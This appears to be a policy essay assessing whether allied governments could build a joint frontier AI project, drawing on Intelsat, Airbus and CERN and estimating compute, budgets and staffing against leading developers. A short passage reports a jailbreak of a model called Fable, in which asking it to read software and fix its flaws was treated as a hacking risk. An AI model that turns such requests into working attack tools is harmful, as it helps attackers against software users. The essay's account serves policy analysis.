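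France and West Germany had to buy American launches for their two Symphonie communications satellites after the Europa II rocket failed and its sponsors abandoned it. The United States agreed on condition that nobody used the satellites commercially, as Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* and Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* both recount. The satellites went up in 1974 and 1975 and each worked for more than eight years, but they carried experiments and humanitarian traffic instead of competing with Intelsat. The episode also persuaded European governments to build a better rocket, Ariane. It first flew in 1979, and Hubert Curien, then the head of the French space agency, called Symphonie its father.

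France had more success in changing Intelsat's rules. Members replaced the interim agreements with a permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. The new arrangements capped the American vote at 40% and ended Comsat's management after a six-year transition. A member that wanted a separate international system now had to consult the others to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The other members had six months to make recommendations, but Rein and Frank point out that these were not binding. By 1989 Intelsat had never objected to a proposal.

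The treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security. This exemption would be a much larger loophole for AI, because a general-purpose model trained for an army can also write software and do research. A member could keep an entire frontier programme outside the joint project by calling it military.

Competitors arrived slowly. Intelsat had the only international system for calls and television in 1970, and by 1990 there were at least five. The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik in 1971, but it remained small. Canada and the United States opened domestic systems, and European and Arab states set up regional ones. In 1984 the United States abandoned the monopoly it had insisted on for Intelsat, when President Reagan declared competing systems to be in the national interest. At first his officials kept those systems out of the public telephone network to protect about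 90% of Intelsat's revenue. In 1988 PanAmSat launched the first satellite owned by a private competitor, and telephone companies opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable.

GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US government's auditors, describes how Intelsat, an organisation with 148 member countries, became a private company in July 2001. Competitors had complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and that nobody could sue it. Its own managers thought that decisions among so many governments took too long. SES (2025), a satellite operator in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of the company in July 2025.

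### What Hadshar and MacAskill infer from Intelsat

Hadshar and MacAskill use Intelsat to argue that allies can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value, and that both the United States and its allies can gain. The United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it. Weighted voting kept it in charge while giving the others some influence. Hadshar and MacAskill also think the founders improved the technology, since the government favoured geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations than AT&T's satellites would have needed. An AGI project could similarly favour safe applications. They argue that Intelsat is a good model if governments want a joint AGI project, but don't claim that such a project is desirable.

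These claims about what is possible are reasonable, but the lesson about speed needs more caution. The founders signed the interim agreements only two years after Congress created Comsat, and Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Hadshar and MacAskill attribute this to a small founding group and a promise to settle permanent terms later. But the Europeans also signed quickly because they had no realistic alternative. They had considered threatening to build their own system but found they lacked the technology.

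The promise to renegotiate was valuable to them because everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. In AGI, its lead might grow. If allies signed a temporary agreement and the United States then pulled much further ahead, the allies would have to negotiate the permanent terms when they were weakest. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that growing American dominance would make such a trade less attractive to Washington, but the allies would have at least as much reason to worry.

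America's control over AI chips resembles its earlier control over satellite launches, but is weaker in two ways. Every satellite needed its own launch, so the United States could set conditions each time, while the owner of a chip can use it for years for almost anything. The United States also did not need allied technology to launch satellites, but it now depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines TSMC uses. Allies therefore have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964.

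### Airbus

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner, the A300. The British government withdrew in 1969, but the other two continued. In December 1970 the French company Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, a group of German firms, set up Airbus Industrie, each owning half. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 with 4.2%, leaving the two founders with 47.9% each. British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979, reducing each founder's share to 37.9%. No partner held a majority, so the French and Germans generally had to agree.

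Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft, but the partners owned the factories. French factories made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, German ones made most of the fuselage, and CASA made the horizontal tail. The British company Hawker Siddeley, which had stayed on as a subcontractor after its government left the project, built the wings. Each country kept much the same job on later models and became very good at it. This arrangement worked better than Symphonie's repeated reshuffling, but it would be hard to copy in AI. Partners can divide up data collection, testing and applications, but training a base model is a single job that runs best in one place.

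Governments paid for much of the development of Airbus aircraft through launch aid, loans that the partners repaid as they sold aircraft. If an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers took the loss. That support mattered in the mid-1970s, when Airbus went more than a year without an order. The American government long complained that launch aid was an unfair subsidy, and the World Trade Organization eventually ruled against some of it and against some of the support Boeing received.

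The Airbus consortium became a normal company in 2001, three decades after its founding. The French, German and Spanish partners had merged in 2000 to form EADS, which took 80% of the new company. Britain's BAE Systems held the other 20% until it sold its stake in 2006.

In one common account, Airbus absorbed Europe's airliner makers and gave the American ones a new competitor. The table counts makers of large jet airliners, not small regional jets.

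| | 1969 | 1985 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | British Aircraft Corporation, Hawker Siddeley, Sud Aviation | Airbus | Airbus |
| United States | Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed | Boeing, McDonnell Douglas | Boeing |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Tupolev, Ilyushin | Tupolev, Ilyushin | Tupolev, Ilyushin |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The number of manufacturers fits this account. One European maker replaced three, which cut the total from eight to six, and Lockheed's departure brought it to five. But "absorbed" overstates Airbus's role, because airlines were losing interest in the European companies' own jets and governments were already merging the companies. France folded Sud Aviation into Aérospatiale in 1970. Britain refused that year to fund a competitor to the A300, and in 1977 it merged its two big manufacturers, whose successor later joined Airbus. Without Airbus, those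 companies might well have become suppliers to Boeing. France's Dassault built an airliner on its own, the Mercure, but sold only ten.

Airlines probably had more real choice in 1985 than in 1969, because one strong European company was a more serious competitor to Boeing than three weak ones. But Airbus may also have contributed to a later fall in the number of American makers. McDonnell Douglas lost market share to both Airbus and Boeing, and Boeing bought it in 1997. Lockheed's exit had more to do with its expensive contest against McDonnell Douglas and the bankruptcy of its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce. Still, a market with room for only two or three companies can lose one when a subsidised newcomer arrives. If frontier AI is such a market, an additional developer might eventually displace an existing one, leaving the total unchanged.

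### The three cases together

| | CERN | Intelsat | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Twelve European states, 1954 | The United States, western European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, 1964 | French and German companies with government support, 1970 |
| Purpose | Pure research | A commercial service with political aims | Selling airliners |
| Largest initial share | 23.84% each for Britain and France | About 61% for the United States | 50% each for the French and German partners |
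| Decisions | One vote per state | Votes by use, with extra support for important decisions | Agreement between the main partners |
| Rule on competing national efforts | None | Forbidden until 1973, then subject to non-binding review | No treaty ban |
| What the count covers | Particle-physics builders in Western Europe | International satellite systems | Large-airliner makers worldwide |
| Count | 0 in 1954, 3 in 1966, 1 after 2007 | 1 in 1970, at least 5 in 1990 | 8 in 1969, 4 in 1998 |

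In every case, the number of builders took decades to change. An observer in 1966 would have called CERN an additional builder, and an observer in 1970 would have called Intelsat a successful monopoly.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Accelerators and airliners stay useful for decades. CERN still uses its 1959 Proton Synchrotron to feed particles into larger machines, and Airbus still sells descendants of the A320, which first flew in 1987. Such a project can lose a few years to negotiation without being ruined, but a frontier model can fall well behind within a year. Building is also faster in AI. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, whereas the owner of a data centre can expand it by adding more standard chips. This speed would help a joint project, but it helps the companies ahead of it just as much.

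Sharing technical secrets would also be more dangerous in an AGI project than it was in Intelsat. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, which was one of its main attractions for the Europeans. This was fairly safe, since a country with the drawings of a satellite still needed a factory to build it and a rocket to launch it. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and only needs chips to run it. It would therefore be much harder for an AGI project to offer its members the same access.

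None of the earlier projects made a product that could do its engineers' work. Boeing's engineers couldn't use one airliner to design the next, so Airbus could catch up gradually. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Frontier models already write much of the software that their developers use, so an AI project that started late might never catch up. However, a late AI developer can distil a leading model, while Airbus had no comparably cheap way to copy a Boeing 747.

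Far more money is also at stake. Hadshar and MacAskill compare a satellite communications market of about $23 billion with an AI market of more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth much more. They think the larger gains could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be valuable to an ally. That is plausible for allies without a frontier developer, but the owners of a leading company would be giving up a great deal and would probably resist or demand enormous compensation.

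The closest precedent for those owners is AT&T, a private company with some of the best technology. But Congress acted before AT&T had a commercial satellite system to lose, whereas today's frontier developers already have products and paying customers. Congress also let the telephone companies buy half of Comsat, and AT&T became the largest shareholder. CERN and Airbus are no better as precedents, because the accelerators that closed belonged to public bodies and the airliner makers that merged were struggling.

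### What three successes can support

People remember CERN, Intelsat and Airbus because they worked, but other joint projects failed. The Europa rocket, which was meant to launch the Symphonie satellites, never put a satellite into orbit. Britain built its first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. In 1973 the computer makers CII of France, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata to compete with IBM. It broke up two years later, after the French government decided to merge CII with an American-owned company. Computers are more like AI than accelerators or aircraft are, so anyone who cites Airbus as a precedent should also consider Unidata.

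Three successes show that allied governments can run a joint project for decades and that national efforts sometimes continue beside it, but not how often either happens. To find that out, someone would have to list all the joint projects governments attempted, including those that collapsed early, and compare them with similar industries that had none. The comparison matters because many national efforts were declining anyway. Nobody knows how long Nimrod would have run without CERN, or how many European airliner makers would have survived without Airbus.

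Intelsat is the most informative of the three cases for an exclusive AGI project because only its members promised not to compete. The United States wanted that promise, had most of the votes and controlled the rockets that any Western competitor would have needed. Even so, the outright ban on competing lasted only eight and a half years.

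## What a joint project would need in money, computing power and staff

A joint project adds a frontier developer only if its best model is no more than about six months behind the leading models at release, and no budget guarantees that. Lawmakers have used training compute as a rough proxy for ability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, but companies can now build leading models with less. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

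A project that kept within six months of the best public models could also still be well over six months behind the models Anthropic uses internally. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published scores for the company's internal models on its own version of Epoch's index. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the gain from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August.

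### Chips and spending at the leading developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American-owned developers use for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
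|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide partly because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and the rest of the business. OpenAI's growth is easier to follow because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity. It had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, and its computing power grew 17-fold over the next two years.

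OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

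Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic has also signed chip contracts worth about $800 billion. Allies shouldn't plan on the leaders running out of money, because Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, looked at how the company pays for its expansion and concluded that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the leaders.

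### What the allies have

The *Blueprint*'s split of the world's AI computing power (75% American, 15% Chinese and 5% European) draws on Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters. The Chinese figure depends somewhat on the measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on who owns the chips, measured by electrical power, and puts China's share at about 11%. It projects that Europe will have about 5% in 2031, so on current plans Europe's share would hardly change.

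The *Blueprint* also gives absolute numbers for October 2025: 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. These come from a database of known clusters that evidently misses most of the world's chips, since by December OpenAI alone was using more than the figure for the United States. The proportions may still be about right.

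A better estimate starts from OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. That implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. If the EU had 5% of that, it had 600,000 to 900,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as SpaceXAI or Meta. But SpaceXAI can decide to use its chips for one model, while Europe's chips belong to many owners, probably including the five American cloud companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count. A treaty among European governments would not give them control over those chips.

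### The European proposal measured against the leaders

Each of the 200,000 GB200 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan contains two graphics processors (GPUs), and Epoch AI counts each of those as 2.53 H100s, so the conversion is:

*200,000 × 2 × 2.53 ≈ 1.01 million H100 equivalents*

At the end of 2025, this would have put the laboratory level with Meta, a little behind Anthropic, and at 58% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI used about half its chips to serve customers in 2025, and the laboratory would probably have served far fewer. That would have left the laboratory with slightly more computing power than OpenAI for research and training. The think tank called for ten times the ambition of the EuroHPC AI Factories, and its number was sensible for the date it had in mind.

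The budget looks less generous, at €31.5 billion over three years. That is €10.5 billion a year, about a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on computing alone. The comparison is a bit unfair to the laboratory, because it would buy chips that last about four years, while Anthropic mostly rents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100 equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, renting the laboratory's million H100 equivalents would cost about $17 billion a year, whereas the think tank expected to buy the chips, networks and buildings for €24.5 billion. Governments willing to pay up front get much more for their money, provided they can keep the machines busy with useful work from the first day.

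### Why a single training run may be affordable

The *Blueprint* projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It started with an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, and assumed that costs would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. At those costs, one run would use a large part of an allied budget.

Kaplan's post suggests that the best developers pay much less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever going above 10^26 in a single run. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million GPU-hours, which would cost $135 million at the 2024 price. Anthropic told Ethan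 Mollick that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

Kaplan said "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting that statement, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5, but even a run of that size would cost only about $400 million on the same assumptions. Anthropic has also confirmed that its figure covers the later stages of training, so it doesn't leave out a large additional cost for reinforcement learning.

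Runs have stayed this cheap because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability, a faster rate than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The paper put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, which made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same tests. A smaller project might gain less, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

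The sixfold figure means that a project with the latest methods can train a model like last year's best for a sixth of the price, while one whose methods are a year out of date pays six times as much as the leaders for the same model. In the second case, a run that costs Anthropic $135 million would cost the project about $810 million, which is not far from the *Blueprint*'s estimate for 2026.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

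One of the shared-model efforts now under way has a yearly figure of 100 million GPU-hours, which makes a useful test. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running constantly. Assume that each is an H100 and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Then the year's total is:

*100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations*

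This is more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, so a project with 100 million GPU-hours could in principle train one model of that size a year. However, it would have to get everything right the first time, because it would have very little computing time left to test methods or repeat a failed run.

If only a tenth of the hours go to one model, it gets 1.4 × 10^25 operations, less than the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield estimated for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The project would still do much better than GPT-4, because methods have improved. With methods improving sixfold a year, 1.4 × 10^25 operations now are worth about 8.6 × 10^25 a year ago, so the project could roughly match a model trained with that many in late 2025. It would be about a year behind, twice the lag that the six-month test allows, even if its staff knew everything the leaders know about training.

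A rough comparison with other machines uses the same arithmetic, counting each of JUPITER's chips as one H100 and assuming that every chip runs all year.

| | H100 equivalents | Operations in a year | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million GPU-hours a year | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | 1.0 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
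| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1.2 million | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

JUPITER could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about four months if nobody else used it, while Anthropic's chips could do it in two and a half days.

### Experiments and users

Anthropic uses its chips most of the time for work other than training new frontier models, and a joint project would need capacity for some of the same work.

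Research is the largest use of computing power. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Final training runs are a small part of research spending. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other exploratory work, and it has seen the same pattern at other companies.

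Experiments matter because researchers usually can't tell in advance which ideas will work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Labour here includes work by AI systems. Suppose a joint project has as much labour as a leader but a tenth of the research compute. Its methods would improve at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. To make up for the missing compute, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli's argument doesn't depend on them, but under any formula of this kind, a project with enough chips for one big run and few to spare will fall further behind each year.

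Reinforcement learning also needs chips and a great deal of preparation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's data show that the base models behind Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly the same on predicting text, yet the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Most of the difference came from later training. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. The *Blueprint*'s partners would share a base model and leave much of the later work to companies in member states. Those companies would have to build comparable environments to turn the shared base model into a frontier product.

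Serving users is easier to budget for. OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 with about half its chips, and that half amounted to about 870,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year. At the same rate, 100 million users would need about 87,000, more than three times JUPITER's capacity but less than a tenth of the proposed European laboratory's. A project could also license its model and have the licensees supply the chips, as the Centre for Future Generations suggests, but it would then earn less and get less feedback from users.

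### Methods that nobody publishes

A joint project can buy chips fairly directly, but not the knowledge of how to use them. The *Blueprint* notes that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents. A patent discloses how an invention works, and its owner may agree to license it. The training methods of these developers are available only to people who have already used them or who rediscover them through experiments.

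AI systems are making this harder for newcomers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how it tracks Claude's share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that the company would also have bought more research compute to supply its faster researchers.

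The disagreement matters to governments deciding what to pay for. If Tadepalli is right, a large order for chips would close more of the gap than METR's estimate suggests. If METR is right, the project needs AI systems that can do research as well as the leading companies' systems can. Subscribing to Claude or GPT would help a lot, but Anthropic and OpenAI would always be using internal models they had not yet released.

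Access to good models would not replace experienced people yet, either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing what to work on. A new laboratory could hand routine work to AI systems, but it would still need people who can judge which experiments are worth running on 10,000 chips for a month.

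### Where the staff would come from

Meta's experience shows how much staff matter. It had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, almost exactly what the European laboratory would have. Yet according to the *Blueprint*, Meta appeared to have struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta can also pay researchers more than any public body can.

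The International Centre for Future Generations accepts that Europe would have to bring in experienced people from industry, especially to build the computing clusters, and cites a study that found 55% of top AI talent in the United States and Britain. It suggests hiring a few famous researchers to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. That worked for institutes that test models, but a laboratory that trains them also needs hundreds of less famous engineers who can keep a very large training run from failing.

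Outside China, most people with that experience work for the leading American AI companies, though not all work in America. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain is on the think tank's list of founding members, so some of the best candidates could change employers without moving. Fifty engineers would be 1% of the staff at an American company of 5,000 and 10% at a European company of 500.

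The European company's engineers would be much easier to hire than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. An average cost of €500,000 per employee allows for salaries far above those at European universities and most start-ups, but senior staff at the American companies also own shares that may be worth many times that. Unless the project deliberately recruited from those companies, its hiring would mostly weaken European developers and bring in people who have never trained a frontier model.

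One remedy would be to reserve the highest salaries for people who now work for the leading companies. European researchers would resent this, but it would bring in the knowledge the project lacks without drawing staff away from Mistral.

### How quickly the estimates age

If the cost of training a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs a $135 million training run today would need a $23 million run in December 2027, so governments that only want a model as good as today's should probably wait. A frontier developer has to match the newest models, and the leaders' spending on compute has been growing three- or fourfold a year. A budget based on what OpenAI or Anthropic spent last year may be three or four times too small by the time a parliament votes on it.

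Petropoulos and colleagues kept the 2024 budget unchanged in their 2025 report. The planned chips would have equalled 58% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026. If its computing power also triples, the same chips will equal 19% of it by the end of that year.

A Joint Undertaking could open in October 2027 if it were set up as quickly as EuroHPC was. If OpenAI kept tripling its computing power every year until then, the laboratory's million H100 equivalents would come to about 8% of OpenAI's total. The share would be 11% if OpenAI grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. By then the same budget would buy better chips than the GB200, but they would have to provide five to seven times as much computing power for the money to restore the position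 that the think tank had planned for.

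## Who would join, and how a joint project changes the race

A joint project can absorb the leading developers only if the United States joins, because most of them are American companies under American law. Without the United States, allied governments could hire engineers away from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they couldn't order either company to stop training models. Their project could at most add another developer to the race, which might make the race more dangerous.

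### What Washington would gain and give up

Forethought lists several ways a joint project would benefit the United States. Allies would share the cost. Countries that make chips and chip-making machines could supply the project first, expand production and stop supplying its rivals. Foreign researchers who are nervous about one country dominating the world might work for a coalition, and so might Americans who would rather not work for their own government. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, point out that other countries could threaten war, or withhold chip-making components, to get hold of a model that one state had built. A coalition would face fewer such threats if those countries were already members.

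Cost-sharing is the weakest of these reasons. Private investors now pay for most frontier AI in America, so joining would cost the US government money even with the allies' help. The allies would cover about 22% of the joint bill if the founders in Forethought's treaty paid in proportion to their shares. The offer of chips is more persuasive, though the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power.

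Forethought also suggests that if Washington preferred to go alone, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start their own "Airbus for AGI". Some might even threaten to attack data centres. Most of these actions would hurt the allies too, but Forethought thinks the threats would be more believable if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. It considers a joint project more likely if leaders expect this, but thinks they are more likely to see AI as about as important as electricity.

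A government that expected to reach superintelligence first would have the most to lose by sharing its lead. Forethought responds that the United States would keep control of most decisions and so give up very little. That control would make the project easier for Washington to join but less attractive to its allies.

Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. If AI followed the same pattern, an ally might have to join the race as another developer before the leader would accept it as a partner.

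### Why allies and companies might refuse

If the United States built AGI alone, its allies would have little control over it and might get few of the benefits. That gives them a strong reason to join an American-led project, but the benefits that Forethought's treaty offers to law-abiding outsiders also make staying out fairly comfortable. Portugal, for example, might get most of what it wanted without paying anything. The Netherlands has a different problem, because its bargaining power comes from ASML. If it promised to supply only the project's members, it would give up much of that power for a small minority of the votes.

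In a project without the United States, the members would have more control but would have to pay for everything. Each has other uses for the money and would prefer the others to pay more. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sorts futures by how quickly the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives such as open models. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the motive and the means to restrict its best models. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to control something essential in the AI supply chain, which helps in almost every future and most of all in that one.

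A joint model would be most valuable if the gap were large. But the gap would be large because the leaders had kept their methods secret, prevented distillation and used far more computing power, which would also make it hardest for a newcomer to catch up. If the gap were small, a newcomer would have a better chance, but allies could instead download an open model for free.

A private company has even more to lose than a leading state. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned a share offering that could value it at more than $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost nearly 100 times the budget of the proposed European laboratory. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies instead, which would be much cheaper. But if five companies competed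 for a single contract, the four that lost would have good reason to lobby against the project.

Still, a company might accept a merger that covered all its competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, but a company that slows down alone mostly gives up customers and influence. A government can make the same demand of every company at once if they are all in its territory. A European project couldn't offer Anthropic a merger on those terms, because Anthropic's main competitors are based in the United States.

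### The June 2026 cut-off

The United States demonstrated its authority over the leading companies on 12 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most capable model. It had also just released Fable 5, a more restricted version, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

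The order targeted foreign customers, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) gave the wrong impression by reporting that the company had pulled its top models from foreign markets. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government has an obvious interest in keeping hacking tools from its enemies, but this account doesn't explain why the government also cut off allies.

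The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious use. The government could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

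AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) appeared a little over five hours after the company received Washington's order. The US government can evidently make a leading company withdraw a product without a new law. No allied government could have forced this withdrawal. Forcing the company to stop training models, or to merge with its competitors, would be a much larger step.

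The order also made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff still lost access. A joint laboratory in the United States with staff from nine countries would have had to send most of its foreign researchers home, or at least cut off their access, unless its treaty exempted them. Allies negotiating such a treaty should ask for a written exemption.

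A future cut-off could be easier for Washington to sustain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, Americans could have kept access to the models in June, and the government would have received fewer domestic complaints.

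Some European lawmakers called America's power to withdraw models a "kill switch". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, also used the June episode to argue that Europe needs its own AI, though he has a commercial interest because Cohere sells an alternative to the American models. The episode is good evidence that allies can lose access suddenly, but weaker evidence that Washington would refuse to share AGI, since the stated reason was a security flaw and the government reversed the decision in less than three weeks.

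### The White House Accord and Carney's appeal

American policy since then has been national and voluntary. In February the White House, in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), had rejected global governance of AI and offered allies American technology instead. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models before release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The government can therefore inspect frontier models without giving allies a vote.

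On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu describes it as industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to laws that might come later. The accord leaves every company free to train its own models, so it doesn't change the number of developers, and no foreign government signed it. That same week, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An exclusive project would need China's consent as well as that of the United States.

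Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has offered the most prominent alternative. He told the World Economic Forum in January that middle powers should act together, partly because shared investment in resilience costs less than each country building its own fortress. The *Blueprint* makes the same argument for sharing a base model. The June cut-off gave other governments a reason to listen, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that more of them now see a need to cooperate. Before the Canada–EU summit in Montreal, Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a Middle Power Charter modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants the charter to cover AI, with each country building critical abilities at home and working closely with trusted partners on the rest.

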